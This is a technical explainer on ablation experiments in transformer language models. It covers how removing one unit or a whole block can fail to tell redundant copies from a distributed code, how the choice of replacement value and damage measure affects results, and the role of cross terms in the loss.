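# Ablating a component versus ablating its function: telling redundant copies from a distributed code in a neural network

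## What an ablation removes, and the two arrangements it has to tell apart

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher removes part of a trained neural network and measures how much worse the network performs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes why the method became more common in work on language models. Earlier studies looked at which words a network attended to, but researchers found that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions. Ablation gives causal evidence, which observing attention patterns cannot provide.

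If removing a part of a network changes nothing, the part may be useless, it may have duplicates, or it may do a small share of a job that many parts do together. The last two are especially easy to confuse, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to explain or edit the network, because a single part is enough to explain a duplicated job but not a shared one.

### Units, heads and the residual stream

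A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. A last step turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

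Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of heads, which move information between positions. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. The feed-forward part consists of hidden neurons, or units, and processes each position separately.

A unit is a simple object. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describes it by two vectors. The unit compares its read vector with the incoming stream and passes the result through a fixed curve, which gives a single number, the activation. It then multiplies its write vector by that number and adds the product to the stream. The write vector is the same for every token, and only the activation changes. For a block, meaning a chosen set of units in one layer, the contribution at token *t* is therefore a sum:

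contribution(*t*) = *a*₁(*t*)·*c*₁ + *a*₂(*t*)·*c*₂ + … + *a*ₙ(*t*)·*c*ₙ

where *a* is a unit's activation and *c* its write vector. Oskin's baseline model has 12 layers with 3,072 units in each, and a stream of 768 dimensions. An earlier paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), uses the same split and calls each term a sub-update. A model with ten layers of 3,000 units makes 30,000 of them for every token, though only a few have a high weight.

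All the units in a layer compute their activations from the same input, so deleting one leaves the others' activations unchanged, and the direct effects of deleting two of them add up exactly, as *Perturbation Probing* (2026) shows from the equations. Later layers receive an altered stream, and their units may respond differently. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part of a layer receives it, adds a complication. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it, for a fixed input, as roughly one scaling factor on all contributions. An ablation can change that factor and therefore the weight of every remaining contribution.

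### Loss, necessity and sufficiency

Damage is usually measured by the loss. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, and this is averaged over text that the model did not see in training. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and at one quarter the loss is 1.39. The best training run of Oskin's baseline averages about 2.94 nats, more commonly reported as a perplexity of 19.0. The damage from an ablation is the number of nats it adds to the average loss.

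An ablation tests whether a part is necessary for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a part as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed. A part is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active.

In practice, a set of components can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, because the network holds another set that can produce the same prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin tested both properties on single predictions of the baseline model, which has 46,080 components, counting feed-forward units and the individual channels of attention heads. Removing the 13 components that contributed most to a prediction was typically enough to change it. Keeping only eight components at that position, with all the others there set to zero, was typically enough to produce it, while eight components drawn at random never did so on any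 of 115 predictions. The small sufficient sets were not unique. Oskin ran the search from two different starting points, and where both runs succeeded, about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common.

### Eight units, arranged in two ways

An operator is one function of the input that a block computes, regardless of which units compute it. One example is "this token opens a clause". Its signal is 1 on *If* and *When* and 0 on *table* and *ran*, and the block adds a fixed vector *v* to the stream whenever the signal is 1.

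Eight units could do this as copies. Each has an activation equal to the signal and a write vector of *v*/8, so together they add *v*. Any one of them could do this alone if its write vector were multiplied by eight.

Eight units could also do it with the activations below, if units 1 to 4 have the write vector *v*/2 and units 5 to 8 have −*v*/2.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Units 1–4 minus units 5–8 |
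|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *When* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *table* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *ran* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The block again adds *v* on *If* and *When* and nothing on the other two tokens, but no single unit has the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0. Unit 1 also fires on *table*, unit 2 also fires on *ran*, and the other units match the pattern less well. This is a distributed code, meaning that the operator can be recovered only from several units together. Here it takes at least two, for instance unit 1 minus unit 7. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others.

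On these tokens the two blocks add identical vectors to the stream, so removing either block whole does identical damage.

Published work does not always distinguish the two arrangements. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer for single-cell biology. Removing features of the same biological pathway together did less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone: 0.74 times the sum for pairs and 0.59 times for triples. The paper connects this with distributed representations in which each feature "carries a redundant copy". By the definitions above, features that each carry the whole signal are copies, not a distributed code.

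A real block may also contain idle units, which fit neither description. An idle unit contributes almost nothing that depends on the input, because its activation hardly changes from token to token or its write vector is close to zero. Idle units do occur. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a model whose feed-forward units mostly combine two detectors, each with a value between 0 and 1. In the most legible version, 11 percent of those detectors had the same value for every input, and a unit that multiplies its two detectors is idle if one of them is stuck at 0.

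Other units are single-purpose, each doing a different job alone. A likely example in the same model is a unit deep in the network that detects newline tokens on unseen text with a score of 1.00, the maximum, though this score does not rule out a second unit that is just as good. Removing a single-purpose unit may greatly harm performance on the few tokens it serves but barely change the average over all tokens, so on that average it can look much like removing an idle unit, which does no harm.

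### Removing a component and removing its function

A component ablation deletes a chosen unit, head or block, regardless of what it computes. A function ablation removes an operator wherever it occurs in the network. Deleting a single unit does not remove the operator in either example block. In the block of eight copies, deleting unit 3 leaves seven eighths of the signal. In the distributed block, deleting unit 1 weakens the clause signal and also disturbs the output on *table*, where unit 1 had been cancelling part of what other units wrote.

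*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses logic gates to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that a part C switches on when A or B is on. If both are on, corrupting only one of them changes nothing at C. If C instead needs both A and B, corrupting either one changes C. Kadem and Zheng apply this to attention heads. When two heads do the same job, removing one suggests that it is unimportant, while removing both suggests the opposite. A head's importance therefore depends on what else is present and is not a property of that head alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, where removing a group of heads together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Some components, known as backups, do little until another component is removed, and then take over its work.

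A large effect also has to be interpreted carefully. If removing a component reliably damages a behaviour, the component is necessary for that behaviour, but *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that this does not show what information the component carries or why the model needs it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if deleting units one at a time gives the same readings for redundant copies and for a distributed code, more deletions of that kind will not distinguish them, and the experimenter needs another kind of measurement.

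### Rank and the singular value decomposition

One candidate starts from everything a block writes to the residual stream. The vectors it writes on many tokens form a table, with one row per token and one column per dimension of the stream. The table below uses three dimensions instead of 768, and its last two columns split each row into two vectors that sum to the original.

| Token | Contribution | First piece | Second piece |
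|---|---|---|---|
| *If* | 9, 6, 6 | 8, 4, 8 | 1, 2, −2 |
| *When* | 6, 6, 0 | 4, 2, 4 | 2, 4, −4 |
| *But* | 6, 0, 12 | 8, 4, 8 | −2, −4, 4 |
| *table* | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Every row of the first piece is a multiple of the vector (2, 1, 2), and every row of the second is a multiple of (1, 2, −2). The contribution on *If*, for example, is four times the first vector plus the second. The rank of a table is the smallest number of fixed vectors needed to build all its rows by scaling and adding. Here the rank is 2, although the table has three columns and three different non-zero rows. A table with 768 columns can have any rank up to 768.

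The singular value decomposition finds such a split for any table and puts the pieces in order of size. It writes the table *M* as

*M* = σ₁·*p*₁*q*₁ᵀ + σ₂·*p*₂*q*₂ᵀ + …

In each term, *q* is a direction in the residual stream and *p* lists each token's weight on that direction. All these vectors have length 1, the *q*'s are at right angles to one another, and so are the *p*'s. The singular value σ is the size of the term, and the two in the example are 18 and 9. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

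The decomposition can also be used to simplify a table. Keeping the *r* largest pieces and dropping the others gives a table as close to the original as any table of rank *r* can be, measured by the sum of squared errors. In the example, the first piece alone accounts for 324 of the total squared size of 405, or 80 percent. Only an experiment on the network can determine whether that piece would also recover 80 percent of the loss caused by removing the block.

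Rank counts the independent directions in what a block writes, however many units write along each one. Eight copies of one operator therefore give a table of rank 1. The distributed block in the earlier example also gives rank 1, because all its units write along *v*. A distributed code produces a high rank when the same units serve many operators that write in different directions.

In the legible transformer that Oskin trained, one kind of unit fires only when both of its detectors are on. Setting a single one of these units to zero changed the loss by a median of about zero. Setting all of them to zero, in every layer, raised the loss by 0.65 nats, which roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token. Both redundant copies and a distributed code would produce this result.

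## Choosing what to write in place of the removed part, and how to measure the damage

A transformer has no built-in value for an absent part. Later layers work on the sum in the residual stream, so an experimenter who removes a unit has to replace its activation with some number. The common choices are zero, the unit's mean activation over a sample of text, and its activation on another input. Oskin points out that the architecture gives no reason to prefer any of them.

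### What each replacement removes and leaves

A component's output at any token is the sum of its mean and a deviation from that mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare two of the replacements. Writing zero removes both parts, while writing the mean removes only the deviation and keeps what the component adds equally to every token. Writing a resampled value keeps the mean on average but replaces the right deviation with a wrong one.

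The clause-opening block from the earlier example writes *v* on *If* and *When* and nothing on the other two tokens. The last column below shows one possible random draw.

| Token | Intact | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If* | *v* | 0 | *v*/2 | 0 |
| *When* | *v* | 0 | *v*/2 | *v* |
| *table* | 0 | 0 | *v*/2 | *v* |
| *ran* | 0 | 0 | *v*/2 | 0 |

Replacing the block's output with zero, its mean, or a resampled value destroys the information about which words open a clause, but each replacement also introduces a distortion. Zero marks *If* as an ordinary word. The mean is a half-strength signal that this block never produces. Resampling uses only values that the block does produce, but it marks *table* as opening a clause.

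Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement, which can make the network process an input as if it were a different one, or can be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream and produce activations that never occurred in training. An ablation should measure only deletion, but the measured damage includes both.

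If the experimenter resamples a block by drawing a separate token for each unit, the activations may form a combination that never occurs in the intact network. In the distributed block of the earlier example, units 1 to 4 might all be 1 and units 5 to 8 all 0, so the block would write 2*v*, twice the most it ever writes in the intact network. Taking all eight activations from one other token avoids this. Zeros and means do not have the problem, because replacing the units one by one gives the same sum as replacing the whole contribution.

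### How much the choice matters

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) gives an example. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens, and some models add register tokens, which correspond to no patch and take over computations about the whole image. Setting DINOv3's registers to zero cut its classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 percent. Replacing them with their mean, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers from another image changed accuracy by about a point at most. Accuracy therefore depended on having register-like values in those positions, and much less on the values for that particular image.

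Replacing a part with its mean can do as much damage as replacing it with zero. Parodi and colleagues found that, for the token that summarises the whole image, both replacements reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can also mislead, because it leaves any constant contribution in place. In Oskin's baseline, about three quarters of the total push that components exert toward or away from a token is constant across positions. The share is about half in GPT-2 and a quarter in two newer models. In one training run, four attention channels had outputs with magnitudes between 115 and 143 at every position, with a spread of only 0.002. Replacing such a channel with its mean changes almost nothing, while zeroing it removes a large vector that later layers have always received. A harmless mean replacement therefore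 shows only that the unit's variation does not matter, and its constant output still might.

Zero ablation and mean ablation have nearly the same effect when a unit's mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method lowered accuracy on grammar tests. The drops had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose units average almost exactly zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where many means are far from zero.

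*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared the three replacements with a fourth, peak ablation, which writes a component's most frequent value. The experiments removed random attention channels from four models. With half the channels removed, the loss of Mistral 7B rose from 1.89 to 2.35 under peak ablation, 2.43 under the mean and 2.49 under zero, but to between 4.52 and 5.88 under resampling. The resampled activations came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, which may explain some of the damage. In RoBERTa, however, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss when 90 percent of the channels were removed.

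Li and Janson instead search for the constant that does the least damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because the expected damage from a random value is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any damage above this minimum is therefore spoofing, an effect of the value written in. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero, 33 percent as much as the mean and 18 percent as much as resampling, so most of the damage measured with the usual methods was spoofing. The drawback is that every unit and every block needs its own search.

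Changing the replacement can affect the size of the damage more than the ranking of components. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and ranked the feed-forward part of the first layer highest whether the replacement was zeros, means or values from another input, though the size of the effects varied. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with means.

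### Removing a few parts or keeping only a few

The choice of replacement value made little difference in Oskin's necessity test, which removed the components credited with a prediction and left the rest of the model intact. The prediction changed in 81 percent of cases when zeros replaced the components, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. The rates were similar because all three replacements remove a large contribution.

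The sufficiency test kept the same components and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. The higher rate with zeros has a cause unrelated to the components kept. Much of the rest of the model's output lowers the predicted token's score, and zeros remove that output, so the token can score higher than in the intact model. For the same reason, Oskin excluded the predictions that survived with nothing kept before counting the small sufficient sets.

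*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model kept about 70 percent of its accuracy when all heads outside one set were zeroed, yet lost less than 6 percent when only that set was zeroed. The paper suggests that such results can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that were interfering.

Removing one unit or a modest block leaves most of the network in its normal state, so it resembles the necessity test. Removing thousands of units across all layers is closer to the sufficiency test, and the result probably depends more on what replaces the removed units.

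### Recomputing or freezing the later layers

After a head is removed, later layers normally recompute their outputs, and their heads may draw on different words than before. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe an alternative called pattern-preserving ablation. They run the intact model and record all the attention weights, which set how much each head takes from each position. They then remove a head and run the model again with the recorded weights. Later heads draw on the same positions as before, although the vectors they take from those positions may have changed. Both methods gave similar results in their study, which compared language models with human reading times.

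Freezing the attention patterns blocks one route to self-repair, since later heads cannot shift their attention to make up for the loss, but later feed-forward units can still respond. Freezing the outputs of all later components measures only the removed part's direct contribution to the answer. Letting everything recompute measures how much the network depends on the part after any compensation.

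The final normalisation can compensate for an ablation even when every other later component is frozen. When Rushing and Nanda (2024) froze those components in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, part of the lost score still came back.

### Four measures of damage

The model's final probabilities come from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers use four measures of damage: the change in the loss, the change in the predicted token's raw logit, the change in that logit's margin over the highest logit among the other tokens, and whether the prediction flips to another token. The table compares these measures for a vocabulary of three tokens, where the predicted token is listed first and is also correct.

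| Effect of the removal | Logits | Change in raw logit | Margin | Loss | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.17 | no |
| Every logit rises by 1 | 4, 2, 1 | +1 | 2 | 0.17 | no |
| Every logit grows by 10 percent | 3.3, 1.1, 0 | +0.3 | 2.2 | 0.14 | no |
| First token falls by 1 | 2, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.41 | no |
| First token falls by 1, then all rise by 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 | no |
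| First token falls by 2.1 | 0.9, 1, 0 | −2.1 | −0.1 | 0.92 | yes |

The raw logit is the least reliable of the four, as the fifth row shows: real damage leaves it unchanged. The final normalisation causes distortions of this kind. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. The outputs of different components often point partly in the same direction, so taking one away tends to shorten the stream. *S* then falls to a smaller value *S*′, and all the logits grow. Rushing and Nanda give the result for a head in the last layer with nothing after it but the normalisation:

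change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a token has a logit of 12, the head contributed 0.3 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.03. The first term is +0.36 and the second is about −0.31, so the token's logit rises even though the removed head was supporting it. Rushing and Nanda measured *S*/*S*′ for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91 percent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 99 percent when they used the mean, and 100 percent when they used zero.

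Oskin uses the margin because subtracting one logit from another cancels any shift common to all logits. Dividing by a smaller number scales the logits instead of shifting them, so it still changes the margin. With a ratio of 1.03, a margin of 2 becomes 2.06. This error of 0.06 is smaller than the 0.36 error in the raw logit of 12, and the scaling cannot change the margin's sign. A common shift doesn't affect the loss either, but the scaling does, because it makes the model more confident in its leading token.

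At the median removal size, the raw logit and the margin gave opposite directions for an effect in 3 percent of cases in Oskin's baseline and 39 percent in GPT-2. At the worst size, the GPT-2 figure was 45 percent. The typical logit of a predicted token in GPT-2 is −77.8, so a small change shared by all tokens can outweigh the effect on one.

A prediction flips when the margin reaches zero. Shifting or rescaling all the logits together cannot cause a flip, but a flip count misses any smaller change in the margin. In the fourth row of the table, the loss more than doubles and the prediction stays the same. Oskin found that removing a component that supplied less than 5 percent of the push toward a token lowered that token's score by about a third of a logit, which is too little to change the prediction unless another token was already close. Flips are also erratic. On 11 to 28 percent of predictions,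 depending on the model, a larger removal restored the original token after a smaller one had changed it.

Flip counts are particularly misleading for comparing the removal of one unit with the removal of a block. Suppose the margin is 2 and each of eight units adds 0.3 to it. Removing any one of them flips nothing, while removing all eight lowers the margin by 2.4 and flips the prediction. Someone looking only at the count could conclude that the units matter only together, although their effects on the margin add up.

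The loss has a milder form of the same problem because it is not linear in the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 3 and the other two tokens have logits of 1 and 0. If removing one unit lowers the correct logit by 0.3, it adds 0.053 nats to the loss, and the separate effects of eight such units sum to 0.43. Removing all eight together lowers the logit by 2.4 and adds 0.94 nats. Removing the block appears to do more than twice the damage of removing its units separately, even though the units are not redundant. The margin is better for checking whether effects add up, while the loss is better for detecting small effects and for averaging over ordinary text, where the correct token is often not the one the model predicts.

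If a removal helps on some tokens and hurts on others, the changes can also cancel in the average loss. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities before and after the removal. This divergence is never negative, so opposite changes cannot cancel.

### What to hold constant when comparing a unit with a block

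Both removals should use the same replacement, including any random draws. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws the replacement for each head once and reuses it in every condition, so that new random values don't create differences between conditions. Both removals should also be tested on the same text, so that differences in difficulty between passages don't affect the comparison.

Ablation effects also need to be compared at the same token positions. Noël studied the features of sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that break a network's activations into simpler parts. Researchers usually measure a feature at the token where it is most active. Across six autoencoders trained from the same starting point, only 13.9 percent of features in one model were most active at the same token. Much of the apparent difference in a feature's effect between autoencoders disappeared when Noël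 measured it at shared tokens. A unit and its block can also be most active on different tokens, so measuring each at its own peak would compare different text.

Noël also recommends leaving out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, where activations can be extreme, and dividing each effect by the size of the change to the stream. This division reversed the result of one comparison. For a block, reporting the effect both with and without this division is useful, since removing many units usually changes the stream more than removing one.

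Rounding can hide a single unit's effect on the loss. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Oskin used in training, can represent numbers between 2 and 4 only in steps of about 0.016, so storing a loss near 2.94 in that format would hide a change of a thousandth of a nat. The intact and ablated runs should use the same precision, and their losses should be computed and averaged in a higher-precision format.

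The last requirement is a random control of the same size, because removing any large set of units does some harm. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* replaced the 1 percent of units most responsive to a grammatical construction with their means, which lowered accuracy by 7.9 percent on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8 percent, so most of the damage was not specific to the chosen units. The damage was more specific for the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the chosen five lowered accuracy by about 40 percent and removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent. For a block of 40 units, the matching control is several random sets of 40 other units from the same layer, and for one unit it is other single units from that layer.

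## Removing one unit and removing the whole block: why the two results do not settle the arrangement

A transformer often tolerates the loss of almost any single part. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads one at a time from a model that translates English into French. They scored its output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. The encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only 8 of them changed the score significantly when removed, and for four of those the score went up. The largest drop was about half a point.

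Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The condition matters because heads that could be removed individually could not all be removed together. In the last of the layers that connect the encoder to the half that writes the French, keeping only the best of the 16 heads lowered the score by 13.56 points. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, note that removing single units from image networks also changes performance little or not at all, and they removed units in groups instead.

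In Oskin's legible transformer, removing any one of the units that need both detectors likewise has almost no effect, while removing them together changes the loss by 0.65 nats. We can use a simplified model of the loss to work out how much we can learn from such a pair of results.

### Single costs and cross terms

In *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022) multiply the output of every head and unit by a number that is 1 in the intact network and 0 after removal. They approximate the loss by a slope term and a curvature term in these numbers. The slope is close to zero in a well-trained network because turning a unit's number down slightly has the same effect as shortening its write vector, which training would already have done if it reduced the loss. Only the curvature term remains, so the damage grows with the square of the change in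 the numbers.

Suppose, more simply still, that the loss rises in proportion to the average squared length of whatever a removal takes out of the residual stream. If two units write the vectors *u*₁ and *u*₂ at a token, and *k* is a constant, then

cost of removing both = *k*·avg|*u*₁ + *u*₂|² = *k*·avg|*u*₁|² + *k*·avg|*u*₂|² + 2*k*·avg(*u*₁·*u*₂)

The first two terms are the costs of removing each unit alone. The last one is the cross term. It is positive if the units tend to write the same thing on the same tokens, zero if their contributions are uncorrelated, and negative if they tend to cancel. A larger set has one cross term for every pair:

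cost of removing a set = sum of its single costs + sum of its cross terms

Removing units one at a time measures the effect of each removal but none of the cross terms, which describe how the units interact. Pruning methods, which delete parts of a network to reduce the compute it needs, often omit the cross terms deliberately because there are far too many pairs to measure. *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a 2021 survey concerned with single weights, lists this omission among the usual assumptions. Kwon and colleagues also begin without cross terms, then add a second step that corrects for interactions within a layer.

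This model treats every direction in the stream as equally important, which is not true of a real network. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, prove a more exact version for damage measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero, however well or badly the model is trained. For small changes, the damage is approximately quadratic in the change, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the change. Each direction is weighted by how strongly the predictions respond to it. These weights alter the size of the terms, but the damage still splits into a term for each removal alone and cross terms.

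The two eight-unit blocks from the clause-opening example show how much the cross terms can differ. The table treats the four tokens as equally common and sets the damage from removing either block to 1.

| Arrangement | Cost of one unit | Sum of the single costs | Sum of the cross terms | Cost of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies | 0.016 | 0.125 | +0.875 | 1 |
| Distributed code | 0.125 to 0.375 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

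Each copy writes an eighth of the signal, so removing one copy raises the loss one sixty-fourth as much as removing the whole block does. The units of the distributed code write larger vectors that partly cancel, so the increases in loss from removing each unit alone add up to more than the increase from removing the whole block.

### A block of 100 units

With only eight units, the increase in loss from removing one unit is easy to tell apart between redundant copies and a distributed code. In a larger block, that increase is small in both arrangements. Suppose removing a whole block of 100 units raises the loss by 1.00 nat.

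In arrangement A, the block computes four equally strong, uncorrelated operators and has 25 copies of each. Removing one whole operator raises the loss by 0.25 nats. A single copy writes 1/25 of that operator's contribution, and the increase in loss scales with the square of the contribution removed, so removing one copy raises the loss by 0.25/625, or 0.0004 nats.

Arrangement B has 100 uncorrelated contributions of equal strength. All the cross terms are zero, and each unit costs 1.00/100, or 0.01 nats.

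Removing one unit has 25 times the effect in B that it has in A, but both effects look negligible beside the effect of 1.00 from removing the whole block. The same calculation works for any block of *n* units that holds *r* equally strong operators with the same number of copies each. If removing the block has effect *C*, removing one unit has effect *C*·*r*/*n*². The lower half of the table applies this formula to 1,536 units, the number in each layer of Oskin's model that fire when both detectors are on, with an assumed block effect of 0.1 nats.

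| Arrangement | Cost of the block | Cost of one unit | Sum of the single costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 operators, 25 copies of each | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| B: 100 uncorrelated contributions | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 operator, 1,536 copies | 0.1 | 0.00000004 | 0.000065 |
| 1,536 uncorrelated contributions | 0.1 | 0.000065 | 0.1 |

The whole set in Oskin's model has 18,432 such units across 12 layers. If they all contributed equally and without correlation, each would account for 0.000035 of the 0.65 nats. A researcher would therefore see a median of about zero even if there were no copies.

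### What exact measurements could separate

In this idealised model, single removals and a block removal can together distinguish A from B if a researcher measures every unit exactly. The effects of removing each unit alone would then add up to 0.04 in A and 1.00 in B (last column of the table), and the researcher could compare that sum with the effect of removing the whole block.

Even with perfect measurements, single-unit increases in loss that sum to 0.04 do not prove that the units are copies. Suppose a block C also has 100 units, and removing any one of them raises the loss by 0.0004. All the units write in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.24 between every pair. Each pair then adds a cross term of 2 × 0.24 × 0.0004, or about 0.00019, when the whole block is removed. The 4,950 cross terms add up to about 0.95, so removing the block raises the loss by about 0.99, almost the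 same as the 1.00 in A.

Each unit in C carries a weak trace of one shared signal and a larger signal of its own, so no unit could replace another. A single unit correlates at only 0.49 with the shared signal, while the sum of all 100 units correlates at 0.98. The shared signal is therefore distributed across the block, but removing any one unit, or the whole block, changes performance by the same amount as it would in a block of copies.

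The arrangement is also ambiguous when the effects of removing each unit alone sum to 1.00 times the effect of removing the whole block. Suppose a block computes two uncorrelated signals, *p* and *q*, with zero mean and equal variance, and writes them along two directions at right angles. It could have one unit for each signal, or it could have one unit with activation *p* + *q* and another with *p* − *q*, whose write vectors mix the two directions so that the block's total output is the same. In the second version, recovering *p* takes both units. In both versions, the cross term is zero and removing either unit has half the effect of removing the block. The sum therefore measures how much the units' contributions overlap, but not where each signal is computed.

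### Why the sums are unreliable in practice

Real networks depart from the quadratic model in several ways, and the departures can be larger than the difference between A and B.

#### Damage that is not quadratic

Removing one unit changes the network only slightly, while removing a block may change it far too much for the approximation to hold. Su and colleagues measured this for whole layers, removing every combination of up to six two-layer groups from three models and up to four from another. In Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the damage from removing the groups together and the summed damage from removing each alone grew from 21 percent of the joint damage for two groups to 50 percent for six.

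Removing two nearby groups together usually did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. But for groups that each more than doubled the model's perplexity when removed alone, the joint damage was far below the sum, because a model that has already failed cannot get much worse. Layers feed into one another, unlike units in the same layer, so these figures do not carry over directly to a block. They still show that joint damage can exceed the sum for reasons other than copying. The curvature of the loss is another such reason, as in the earlier example of eight units that each lower a logit by 0.3.

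A small leftover slope in the loss is enough to distort the result of removing one unit. Suppose that training stopped slightly short of the optimum, or that the test text differs slightly from the training text, and that the slope adds 0.0001 nats to the 0.1 nats from removing the whole 1,536-unit block. This would be too small to notice in the block result, but one unit's share is 0.00000007 nats, more than the 0.00000004 nats that the quadratic term gives for a copy. If the slope had the opposite sign, removing the unit would appear to improve the network.

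#### Decisions that survive any one removal

In the earlier logic-gate example, either of two inputs was enough to switch on a third part. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that it can arise in neural networks when either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this case, an OR gate, from an ADDER gate, which responds to the sum of its inputs. They argue that ablation finds all the inputs of an ADDER gate but not all those of an OR gate. The copies in arrangement A form an ADDER gate if later layers respond in proportion to what they receive, and something closer to an OR gate if those layers saturate.

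A group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, comes close to the OR case. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found that these neurons promote words that start with a vowel after the article *an*. The researchers zeroed all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, except four that are important on a large share of all text. The divergence from the intact model's predictions was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with all six removed. Removing any one of the six gave a divergence between 0.06 and 0.07.

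If the six neurons were equal copies under the quadratic rule, removing any one of them would have raised the divergence by about 0.12. The observed increase was at most 0.01, which suggests that the damage starts more slowly than a quadratic, though the comparison is rough because most of the neurons in those layers were already gone. The neurons are also not equal. The strongest one alone kept the divergence down to 0.68, but removing it from the full group still changed almost nothing.

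Mueller doubts that complete overdetermination is common. When several components of a neural network cause the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when Mueller's paper was written.

#### Measures that hide the cross terms

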